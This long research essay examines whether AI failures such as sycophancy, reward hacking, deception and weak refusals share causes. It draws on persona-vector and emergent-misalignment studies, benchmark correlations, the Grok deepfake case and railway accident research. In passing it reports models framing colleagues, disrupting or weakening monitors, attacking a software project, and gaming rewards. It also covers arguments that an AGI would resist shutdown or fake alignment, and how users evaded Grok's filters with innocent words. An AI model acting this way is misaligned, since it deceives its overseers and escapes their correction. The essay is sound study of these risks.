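OpenAI searched a dictionary of features for whatever had changed. In their 2025 work with Anthropic on persona vectors, Runjin Chen and colleagues instead started from traits they had chosen. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). The researchers prompted a model to show each trait and then to suppress it. The persona vector for a trait is the model's average activations when prompted to show it minus the average when prompted to suppress it. Researchers can steer a model with this vector, as OpenAI did with its features.

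Persona vectors can also measure how fine-tuning shifts a model's traits. If training changes the model's average activations by Δ, and v is the persona vector for a trait, scaled to length 1, the shift towards that trait is Δ · v. Chen and colleagues found that these shifts predicted how a model's personality would change, and that training data aimed at one trait could also strengthen the others.

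Some of that joint movement may come from overlap between the vectors. Suppose the vectors for evil and sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.3. Training that moved a model 10 units along the evil vector and did nothing else would also show up as a shift of 3 units along the sycophancy vector. Researchers would have to count how often the model flattered people to find out whether it had become more sycophantic.

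A single vector for sycophancy can also hide differences that matter to users. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors for evil and sycophancy form mostly early in pretraining, before anyone trains the model to please a judge. But emotional validation was rare in the sycophantic text that the researchers used to compute the vector. A monitor built on such a vector might therefore miss the validation that state attorneys general complained of in chatbots. The finding fits the work of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could change a model's false agreement while barely affecting its praise.

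### One bad character or several?

Later studies disagree about how general these internal patterns are. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for features on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The web documents most closely connected to these features were often stories about villains and domination.

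Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training by giving a model the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. The difference patterns for four unrelated subjects had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random patterns. Blocking the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

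That is not strong evidence for a common mechanism, because blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. A model that never learns to give bad advice has nothing to generalise from. The experiment shows that the pattern is necessary for the whole process in that model, but not whether it is necessary for the step from narrow to broad bad behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues against explaining emergent misalignment by a single evil persona. The researchers measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to be less malicious on questions further from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A model that had simply become evil would not be expected to show this pattern, and models prompted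 to act evil did not show it consistently.

The researchers also compared the internal directions for misalignment produced by different training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, which means they were unrelated. The researchers then tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction from its activations. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

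A common mechanism should pass this kind of test, and here it failed. The form of the training data may be part of the reason. With the same content, data written as code produced only about half as much misalignment on average as data written as advice or ordinary chat. The medical and financial datasets both contain questions from people seeking advice, which may be why their directions are similar. A monitor tuned to one source of misalignment could therefore miss another, even though the two models sound equally malicious.

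### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

It is still odd that a model learns to be bad in general when its training rewards only bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) argues that the general behaviour is easier to induce than the specific one.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can learn to give bad medical advice by strengthening an existing "bad adviser" feature, which affects every subject, or by building a new one that affects only medicine. Each unit of the existing feature raises the log-odds of bad medical advice by 2, and each unit of the new one raises them by 0.5. Gradient descent changes each feature in proportion to its effect, so it strengthens the existing feature four times as much. Each unit of that feature also has four times the effect, so its total contribution is 16 times as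 large. The existing feature therefore accounts for about 94% of the increase in log-odds, and strengthening it changes the model's behavior in every other subject, even though the training data doesn't require any change outside medicine.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 schedules for how fast a model learns during fine-tuning, hoping that one would lead it to the narrow solution. None produced a model that behaved better elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. They used only one model and one subject for this test, so another combination might work, but the result is consistent with Soligo's argument. For developers, this means that a small flaw in training data on one subject may affect how a model behaves on others.

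### Good training can spread too

Emergent misalignment experiments use deliberately bad data, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary training affects several failures together. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran the opposite experiment. They trained two models with the same amount of computation, 95% of it on the same data. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard tasks, while the other was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution in conversations about health.

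The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The improvement on a test of general misalignment was small enough that it could be due to chance. In another experiment, training that left out health and science improved answers about health and mental health.

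Some of these gains could have come from greater caution, since more cautious models refuse more. In a model trained on many subjects, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But the model still did better than the comparison model on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither had refused. They also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for ordinary helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement, so the reward for good conduct mattered and the subject of the conversations did not explain the gains.

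This is the best evidence so far that work on an everyday problem can reduce failures relevant to catastrophic risk. But it comes from one company's models, and the training rewarded broad virtues rather than targeting a single fault. A developer who only taught a model to stop praising users' business plans might not see the same benefit.

### Do models that fail one test fail the others?

Comparing models shows whether failures that can change together in experiments on a single model also occur together in released products. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios in which behaving well had some downside. They then looked for a hidden quantity that could account for the correlations among the scores. In the simplest version, a model's standardised score on a behaviour is λ × g plus a term specific to that behaviour,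 where g is the model's general tendency to behave well and λ, the loading, measures how closely the behaviour follows g. Squaring the loading gives the share of the differences between models' scores on that behaviour that g accounts for.

| Behaviour tested | Loading | Share accounted for by g |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 0.955 | 91% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Avoiding reward hacking | 0.859 | 74% |
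| Refusing harmful content | 0.663 | 44% |

One such quantity accounted for 60% of the variation across all 37 behaviours. If the figures are taken at face value, the four failures have a lot in common, with refusals the least connected. The figure for refusals may be too low, because most models did very well on that test and their scores differed little.

The pattern has other possible explanations, though. The general score had a correlation of 0.72 with a measure of capability, so about half of its variation could reflect how capable a model is. A company that invests heavily in safety will usually work on all four failures, which would make their scores rise together even if the failures had separate causes. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this, and also that 24 models is a small sample for 37 behaviours. One AI judge scored every scenario in the main analysis, so its biases could have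 made the scores correlate, although human ratings mostly agreed with its verdicts.

Larger and more varied comparisons find less evidence of a common source. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight established tests. A single hidden quantity fitted the results badly, but three fitted them much better: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses is almost no guide to how truthful it is. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests also tended to reject harmless ones, so a high refusal score can partly reflect indiscriminate caution. None of the eight tests covered reward hacking.

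Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's own models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on tests that did include reward hacking, sycophancy and scheming. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but far below the 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found. One likely reason for the gap is that all the models came from the same company, so differences in how much companies invest in safety could not raise the correlation.

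Low correlations don't prove that the failures are separate either, because the tests are unreliable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability rank models similarly, while tests meant to measure the same safety concept often don't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four tests of agents. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. Noisy tests make real connections look weak. If two failures had a true correlation of 0.8, but only half the variation in each test's scores reflected the failure it was meant to measure, the observed correlation would be 0.4.

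### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many popular safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model, do nothing specific about safety, and present the higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. Two such benchmarks would also correlate with each other just because both measured ability, which would make separate failures look like a single failure.

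*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the 2024 data to examine the benchmarks that had passed this check. Many of them, including one for sycophancy, had very low correlations with one another. The exception was three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which measure nearly the same thing. Without the tests that mostly track capability, then, the older measures seem much less closely related.

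The relation between capability and safety varies with the set of models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) first found a rank correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment across 21 models, which would mean that more capable models behaved better. Six newer models showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of +0.54. Across all 40 models in the final set, the correlation was −0.16.

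### A rank correlation by hand

Four of the models in the replication by Golechha and colleagues show how easily a small sample can mislead. The researchers published how often each model framed a colleague and how often it disrupted a monitor. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' rankings on these two rates agree. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

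| Olmo model and run | Framing a colleague | Rank | Disrupting a monitor | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first run | 65% | 1 | 4% | 4 | 9 |
| 7B, second run | 39% | 2 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| 32B, first run | 25% | 3 | 9% | 3 | 0 |
| 32B, second run | 15% | 4 | 15% | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. Models that framed colleagues more tended to interfere with monitors less, but four models are too few to make this strong evidence. They can fall in only 24 orders, and 8 of those give a correlation at least this far from zero, so two unrelated behaviours would produce such a result a third of the time. The four models are also two runs each of two sizes, so they provide less independent evidence than four unrelated models would.

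Chance produces smaller correlations when more models are compared. If two behaviours are unrelated, the standard deviation of ρ across n models is 1/√(n − 1), so ρ will usually fall between about −0.41 and 0.41 for 24 models, and between −0.17 and 0.17 for 134. These ranges assume that the models are independent, but many share a developer, training data or an ancestor. A regulator who compared the five or six leading models on two tests would learn almost nothing about whether the failures tend to occur in the same models.

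### Which kind of sharing?

Of the three ways failures could be shared, the evidence is strongest that changing one failure can change another. The connection is clearest between cheating and deception. Teaching models to cheat made them more deceptive in OpenAI's experiments, and rewarding good conduct in conversations about health reduced both. Refusals are less closely connected, since a model that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily malicious, and models with strict refusals are no more truthful than others. The link to sycophancy is the least certain. Sycophancy scores correlate with the others in one comparison between companies, but nobody has shown that reducing sycophancy alone makes a model cheat or deceive less.

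The evidence partly supports a common source, but it fits a few overlapping mechanisms better. Some features can produce several kinds of misconduct, and these features seem to come from characters that models learn in pretraining. However, the directions that control misalignment differ with the training data, and removing the wrong one can make a model worse.

The experiments provide the least evidence on whether the failures come from the same training pressure, because in most of them researchers introduced the bad behaviour deliberately. The failures may be connected even without a common pressure. Human judges rewarding flattery and automatic graders missing cheating are separate flaws in training, but both could strengthen the same dishonest character in the model. Fixing one flaw would then weaken that character, but the other would still reinforce it, so each would need its own fix.

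## Which harms do not come from these failures?

Even if a developer fixed a model's flattery, cheating, deception and weak refusals, people could still come to harm through it. The strongest argument for dividing oversight is that most everyday harm comes from biased data, product decisions and careless handling of personal information, while catastrophic harm would come mainly from people who set out to cause it.

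### Bias and lost privacy

Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its own past decisions. Its managers interviewed 30% of qualified applicants from one district and 20% of equally qualified applicants from another, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. A tool that learns this record perfectly will give the first group a score of 0.30 and the second a score of 0.20. If the company then sets the cutoff for interviews at 0.25, it will interview all the qualified applicants from the first district and none from the second. Deleting addresses from the data may not help, because the name of a school can reveal roughly where an applicant lives.

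A lending tool trained on past loan decisions can go wrong in the same way. The cause resembles reward hacking in one respect, since the hiring tool's developer scored it on managers' past decisions but wanted to know who would do the job well. But the tool has found no exploit. It reproduces the record accurately, and the fault lies in the record and the cut-off. Many such tools are simple statistical formulas, so making chat models more honest would not fix them. EU law classes AI used in employment and essential services, including credit, as high-risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament press release on changes to that law, members proposed that the rules for these systems apply from December 2027.

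People can lose privacy before a model is used, when its developer collects their posts and photographs without asking. They can also lose it through what the model infers about them. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites research in which AI inferred facts about people's mental health from what they wrote on social media. If an employer asks for such an inference and the model gives an accurate one, the model has been honest and obedient. A developer could train the model to decline, and answering would then be a weak refusal. But a facial recognition system that identifies protesters for the police doesn't converse with its users, so it can't refuse them in the same way.

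### Grok and the "Edit Image" button

The best-documented case of sexual deepfakes involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Users soon began using Grok to undress women and children in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

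Canada's privacy commissioner investigated and published the findings in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026). The commissioner took no position on the number of images but concluded that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because they had no valid consent from the people depicted and because a reasonable person would find the practice inappropriate. The companies had argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

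Most of the faults in the findings concern the product. Images requested from the @Grok account in a public thread appeared publicly in that thread, while images from the separate Grok app stayed private unless someone shared a link. Yet xAI had not assessed the risks of the @Grok account separately, and had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. X and xAI started their crisis protocol on 28 December but took more than ten days to add the main technical limits. X later reported that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say how many there had been. Both companies refused to suspend the image tool pending proof that their safeguards worked, and the commissioner left the complaint unresolved. In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for privacy laws that include fines and the power to make orders.

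Other authorities have also looked for fault in the service. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 (*Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*). The European Commission has its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI, however, sued a user who had made sexualised images of adults and children with Grok, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

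The case partly involves one of the four failures, because Grok's refusal was weak. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but the companies said that users had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". This weakness would have mattered far less without a button under every photograph and automatic publication of the results. A new EU ban reflects this mixture of causes. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), since 2 December 2026 it has covered both systems designed to make such images and systems that foreseeably and repeatably make them because they lack reasonable safeguards.

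### Features that hold attention

Some everyday harm involves no chat model. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". A later preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission), concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of the system that chooses the videos. That system is a form of AI, but if it keeps a teenager watching until two in the morning, it may be working as the company intended.

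Missing protections for children also come from product choices rather than model failures. *EU charges TikTok with failing to protect children's privacy under the DSA* (2026) describes a July finding that 13- to 15-year-olds could easily make their accounts public, and that anyone online could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. A chatbot company can make similar choices, such as leaving out an age check or sending a lonely user a message to bring them back. It could reverse either choice without retraining its model, but flattery that the model had learned from human ratings would remain after those changes.

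People can also use AI to make harmful material that a platform then spreads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated likenesses of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and make scams easier to report, neither of which involves changing an AI model.

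### The causes of 499 incidents

These cases could be unrepresentative, so it helps to count. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, which they presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES), took every incident involving generative AI from two public databases, 499 in all. Two researchers read the reports and recorded who suffered harm, what the harm was, and every technical or human fault that had most directly contributed to it. They sorted the faults into 14 kinds in four groups:

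| Group | Incidents | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Invented facts (56), failure to meet expectations, such as gibberish (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety features (13), poor common sense (2) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), demand for resources (3) |
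| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about limitations (3) |

The figures add up to more than 499 because one incident can have several faults. For instance, a chatbot may invent legal cases, and a lawyer may then cite them in a brief without checking them.

None of the 14 kinds exactly matches sycophancy, reward hacking, deception or weak refusals, but the counts allow a rough estimate of how many incidents came from these four failures. The closest match is between weak refusals and two of the kinds, weakness against adversarial prompts and failed safety features, which together account for at most 32 incidents, or 6%. If every fault in development and evaluation came from one of the four failures, the share would be 118 incidents, or 24%. That figure is too high, because most invented facts are probably errors or guesses rather than deception.

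The largest uncertainty is how many of the 198 malicious-use incidents involved a weak refusal. If all of them did, the four failures could explain up to 316 incidents, or 63%, leaving at least 183 unexplained. But many of the 198 involved deepfakes, and every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind fake nude images used an open model such as Stable Diffusion. People who build tools to make such images don't intend them to refuse, so these incidents don't show a refusal failing. The four failures therefore more plausibly explain between 6% and 24% of incidents.

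The databases have biases that probably make this estimate too low. They record single events, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months of flattering conversation. Journalists report celebrity deepfakes, but a customer may never notice that a program passed its tests by cheating. Companies also have little reason to publish faults they find in their own testing. The study predates most of the lawsuits over chatbots and the agent incidents of 2026, and it contains five deaths and one case of self-harm. When a report didn't establish that anyone had suffered harm, the researchers assumed the worst. They treat the links between faults and harms as correlations.

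Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake video, and this result depends less on how the researchers classified faults. Testing a model for honesty towards its users would do little to protect these people.

### Is safety a property of the model?

If a model lacks the information to tell that it is helping a criminal, it makes little sense to call that help a model failure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that misuse usually happens this way. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

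They extend the argument to biological weapons. A would-be terrorist has to obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory and spread the result, and most questions about those steps are ordinary questions about biology. In this clearest case of catastrophic misuse, a capable model correctly answers requests that its developer wanted it to answer. Filters that catch openly dangerous requests would miss many of these. A more capable model makes the problem worse because it can help with more of the hard steps, while the questions look just as innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at the point where an attack reaches its target. Email scanners, for example, stop phishing emails regardless of who wrote them.

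In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't know whether the person in an intimate image has consented, so it can protect people only by refusing all such images, which they consider worthwhile. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters asked Grok to alter photographs and, in many prompts, gave it this information by saying that the subject did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases, according to TechStory, including 17 in which the reporters had said they would use the image to degrade the person. In a second batch, it did so in 29 of 43 cases. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the same or nearly identical requests.

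Missing context can't explain those results. Grok differed from its rivals in some way, but the reporters tested whole products, so the difference could lie in the filters as well as the models. A malicious user could also leave out the warning about consent, and then only a blanket refusal would help.

The model's disposition played a clearer role in Claude Mythos 5's attempted attack on a real software project. No user had asked for the attack, so no user had hidden a criminal purpose from the model. Better containment could have blocked the attempt, but the tendency to attack came from the model and reappeared in simulations.

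Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also make an exception for sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, which fits these cases better than a general rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore good evidence that a frontier regulator can't prevent misuse by examining models alone, but much weaker evidence that examining them is pointless.

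### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes nearly every protection the developer has built. The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, and a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief can use the model as freely as anyone can use an open-weight model. Thieves would gain most from models that a company has withheld because they are too dangerous to release.

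Model weights get stolen because of poor security, and a perfectly honest model would be just as easy to copy unless the model itself helped the thief. A thief could then use the model to attack hospitals or power grids. For a sense of scale, Bales cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which did not depend on AI and cost £92 million, well below the billion-dollar threshold. Bales described the hacking abilities of language models as rudimentary in February 2025, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos the following year because of such abilities. California requires stolen weights to be reported only if the theft leads to injury, so the state might learn of a theft only after an attack.

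### When ordinary harms combine

Harms with separate causes could still contribute to the same disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the "decisive" route, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined 2040 that doesn't require any model to deceive its developer. In this scenario, fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

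Bales calls a similar process a polycrisis and divides the case for it into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim matters most here, and Bales supports it by describing how some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can lead to unrest and weaken governments. Constant emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Wealthy people can buy protection and so have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

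Suppose, for example, that a society can resolve 100 units of trouble a year, and that fraud, unemployment and cyberattacks each cause 40. Together they cause 120, so 20 units go unresolved each year and the backlog reaches 200 after ten years. Any two of them cause only 80, so removing any one would prevent the backlog. In this model, a consumer agency that reduced fraud would also reduce the risk of collapse, even though fraud shares no technical cause with the other two.

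Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control. Institutions could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or easily measured targets such as economic output. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. The last possibility does involve model failures, and a model that evades its developer is more dangerous when the institutions that might contain it are already failing.

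This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but neither paper estimates how likely it is. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside AI's benefits and the ways harms might offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Covid shows that a crisis can exhaust institutions, but that is far short of permanent collapse. If the accumulative view is right, though, a law that counts deaths in a single incident and a database that records only sudden events would both miss the gradual process.

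### Ten harms by cause and severity

The same type of cause can lead to both minor and severe harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises an international expert report that groups AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use ranges from fake content that hurts one person to bioterrorism, and malfunctions range from a faulty product to loss of control over AI systems. The table below classifies ten harms the same way, by cause and potential severity.

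| Harm | Main cause | Severity | Role of the four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified applicants | Biased records and a poorly chosen cut-off | Everyday | None |
| A company collects or infers private facts | Data practices | Everyday | Usually none |
| A user makes a sexual deepfake | User's intent and missing safeguards | Everyday | Weak refusal, if the developer meant the model to decline |
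| An app keeps a child awake at night | Product design | Everyday | None |
| A chatbot encourages a delusion | Training that rewards agreement | Everyday | Sycophancy |
| An agent falsely reports a complete security check | Training that rewards apparent success | Usually everyday, but catastrophic if the check protects something dangerous | Reward hacking, sometimes deception |
| A terrorist gets help with a pathogen | User's intent | Catastrophic | Weak refusal, unless every question looks harmless |
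| A thief uses stolen weights to attack a power grid | Poor security | Catastrophic | Usually none |
| Agents disable monitoring and evade control | The model's own tendencies and weak containment | Catastrophic | Reward hacking and deception |
| Many smaller harms wear down institutions | Interaction between harms | Potentially worse than catastrophic, but with no single incident | Not required, though any of the four could add to it |

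## Can small failures warn of large ones?

Small incidents are common and disasters are rare, so small incidents would be very useful if they warned of disasters. Safety researchers have debated whether they do since the 1930s, mostly for factories, railways and mines, and philosophers have made a similar argument about AI. For example, a regulator who learns that coding agents keep filing false reports about billing software might reasonably wonder how the same model behaves when it guards something dangerous.

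### Dung's argument

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung reasons from the features of present failures rather than their number. Dung calls a system misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to. The two examples are ChatGPT, which in early 2023 often made up facts and could be talked into offensive remarks, and an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a place where it could score more by circling endlessly, crashing into a wall and another boat, than by racing.

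The argument requires these to be failures of goals rather than ability. For the boat, racing normally is easier than finding the loop, and a weaker agent might have missed it and raced as intended. ChatGPT often did better when users reworded a request, so it already had the knowledge it needed. The argument fits the boat better than it fits made-up facts, many of which are simple mistakes or guesses. A clearer case came later, when GPT-5.6 Sol broke test rules it had considered in its reasoning.

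Dung then claims that misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. Evidence since 2023 has strengthened this premise. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and training on insecure code changed a model's answers about unrelated subjects.

The evidence is more mixed on Dung's claims that misalignment is hard to remedy and is the default result of machine learning. The wide range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce a fault. OpenAI's training on health conversations reduced several failures at once. But some repairs leave bad behaviour that reappears when something triggers it. Misalignment may still be the default, but it is less clear how much effort developers need to avoid it.

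Dung also gives two reasons for optimism. A more capable model may learn the intended lesson from human feedback more reliably, and companies have less reason to release misaligned systems because they tend to be less useful. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the second reason. Flattery is an exception. Cheng and colleagues found that it makes people more willing to return, so commercial pressure may favour it.

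Dung argues that as systems become more capable, people will find it harder to check their work, and the systems will get better at finding exploits. At the extreme, Dung expects a superintelligent system to find every possible way to hack its reward. Greenblatt's experience with long projects supports the claim about checking. More capable models can cheat in worse ways, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model that Gray Swan tested. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained often gave up after trying one exploit.

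Dung's remaining premises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that surpasses people in some important areas and has some competence in many others. Such a system would have a reason to resist shutdown or retraining, since either would make almost any goal harder to achieve. If it understood its own training, it would also have a reason to appear aligned until people could no longer stop it. This pretence is more plausible because models are getting better at recognising tests. There is less evidence for lasting resistance. OpenAI's agents weakened a monitor, but METR judged in early 2026 that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust.

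If developers build AGI in the coming decades, aligning it might be very difficult. Developers currently fix most faults by trial and error, but that method fails if the first serious error prevents any further correction. In that case, they would have to learn enough from small failures beforehand, which is possible only if small and large failures have something in common.

### Heinrich's triangle

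Herbert Heinrich, who had worked in American insurance, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. In *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) shows that later writers used the triangle to support two claims and often confused them.

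Researchers have found different ratios of minor to serious injuries, which casts doubt on the claim that the ratio is stable and that halving minor injuries would therefore halve serious ones. Bird, who analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies, found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage for each serious injury. The ratio also depends on the type of work. People who maintain railway track tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between.

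The other claim, the common cause hypothesis, is that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. This could be true even if the ratio varied widely. At a level crossing, for example, failed warning lights or a driver trying to beat the train could cause either a near miss or a fatal crash. The number of deaths depends on other things, such as the train's speed and how many people are on board.

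Heinrich's own evidence for the hypothesis was weak. He drew on 50,000 accidents but assigned only one cause to each and didn't explain how. In the 1980 edition of the book, his two co-authors rejected the hypothesis. They pointed out that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Wright replies that they confused the causes of accidents with the ratio between severities. That objection to their logic is fair, but the figures still matter in practice, because a manager who watches only minor injuries will get little warning of an electrocution.

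### The railway test

Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company and published the work with Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004. Seventeen of the incidents had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. The records came from formal inquiries, from investigations of trains that had passed a red signal, and from confidential reports by drivers, whom Wright then interviewed. Wright read each record and assigned a total of 750 causes, using a list of 21 types that included lapses of attention, fatigue, poor maintenance and faulty procedures.

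The formal inquiries went deeper than the other investigations, so they would probably have found more causes in any incident. Wright therefore compared each cause's share of the total across levels of severity. If attention lapses made up a fifth of the causes of near misses, for instance, then under the hypothesis they should also make up about a fifth of the causes of deaths and injuries.

Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly:

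| Cause | Share in deaths and injuries | Share in near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in reasoning about an unfamiliar problem | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Poor training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Faulty procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis. Even the three differences may partly reflect who investigated, because managers ran the formal inquiries and may be quicker than drivers to look for problems with training and procedures.

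But the study could have missed real differences. The 17 most serious incidents supplied only 78 of the 750 causes, fewer than four for each item on the list, and a sample that small can reveal only large differences. The categories are also broad. Inattention can make a driver overshoot a platform or hit another train, but that does not mean every platform overshoot could have become a collision. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later Dutch study, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. The two studies are moderate evidence that near misses can reveal the causes of serious railway accidents.

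### Which minor incidents could have killed someone?

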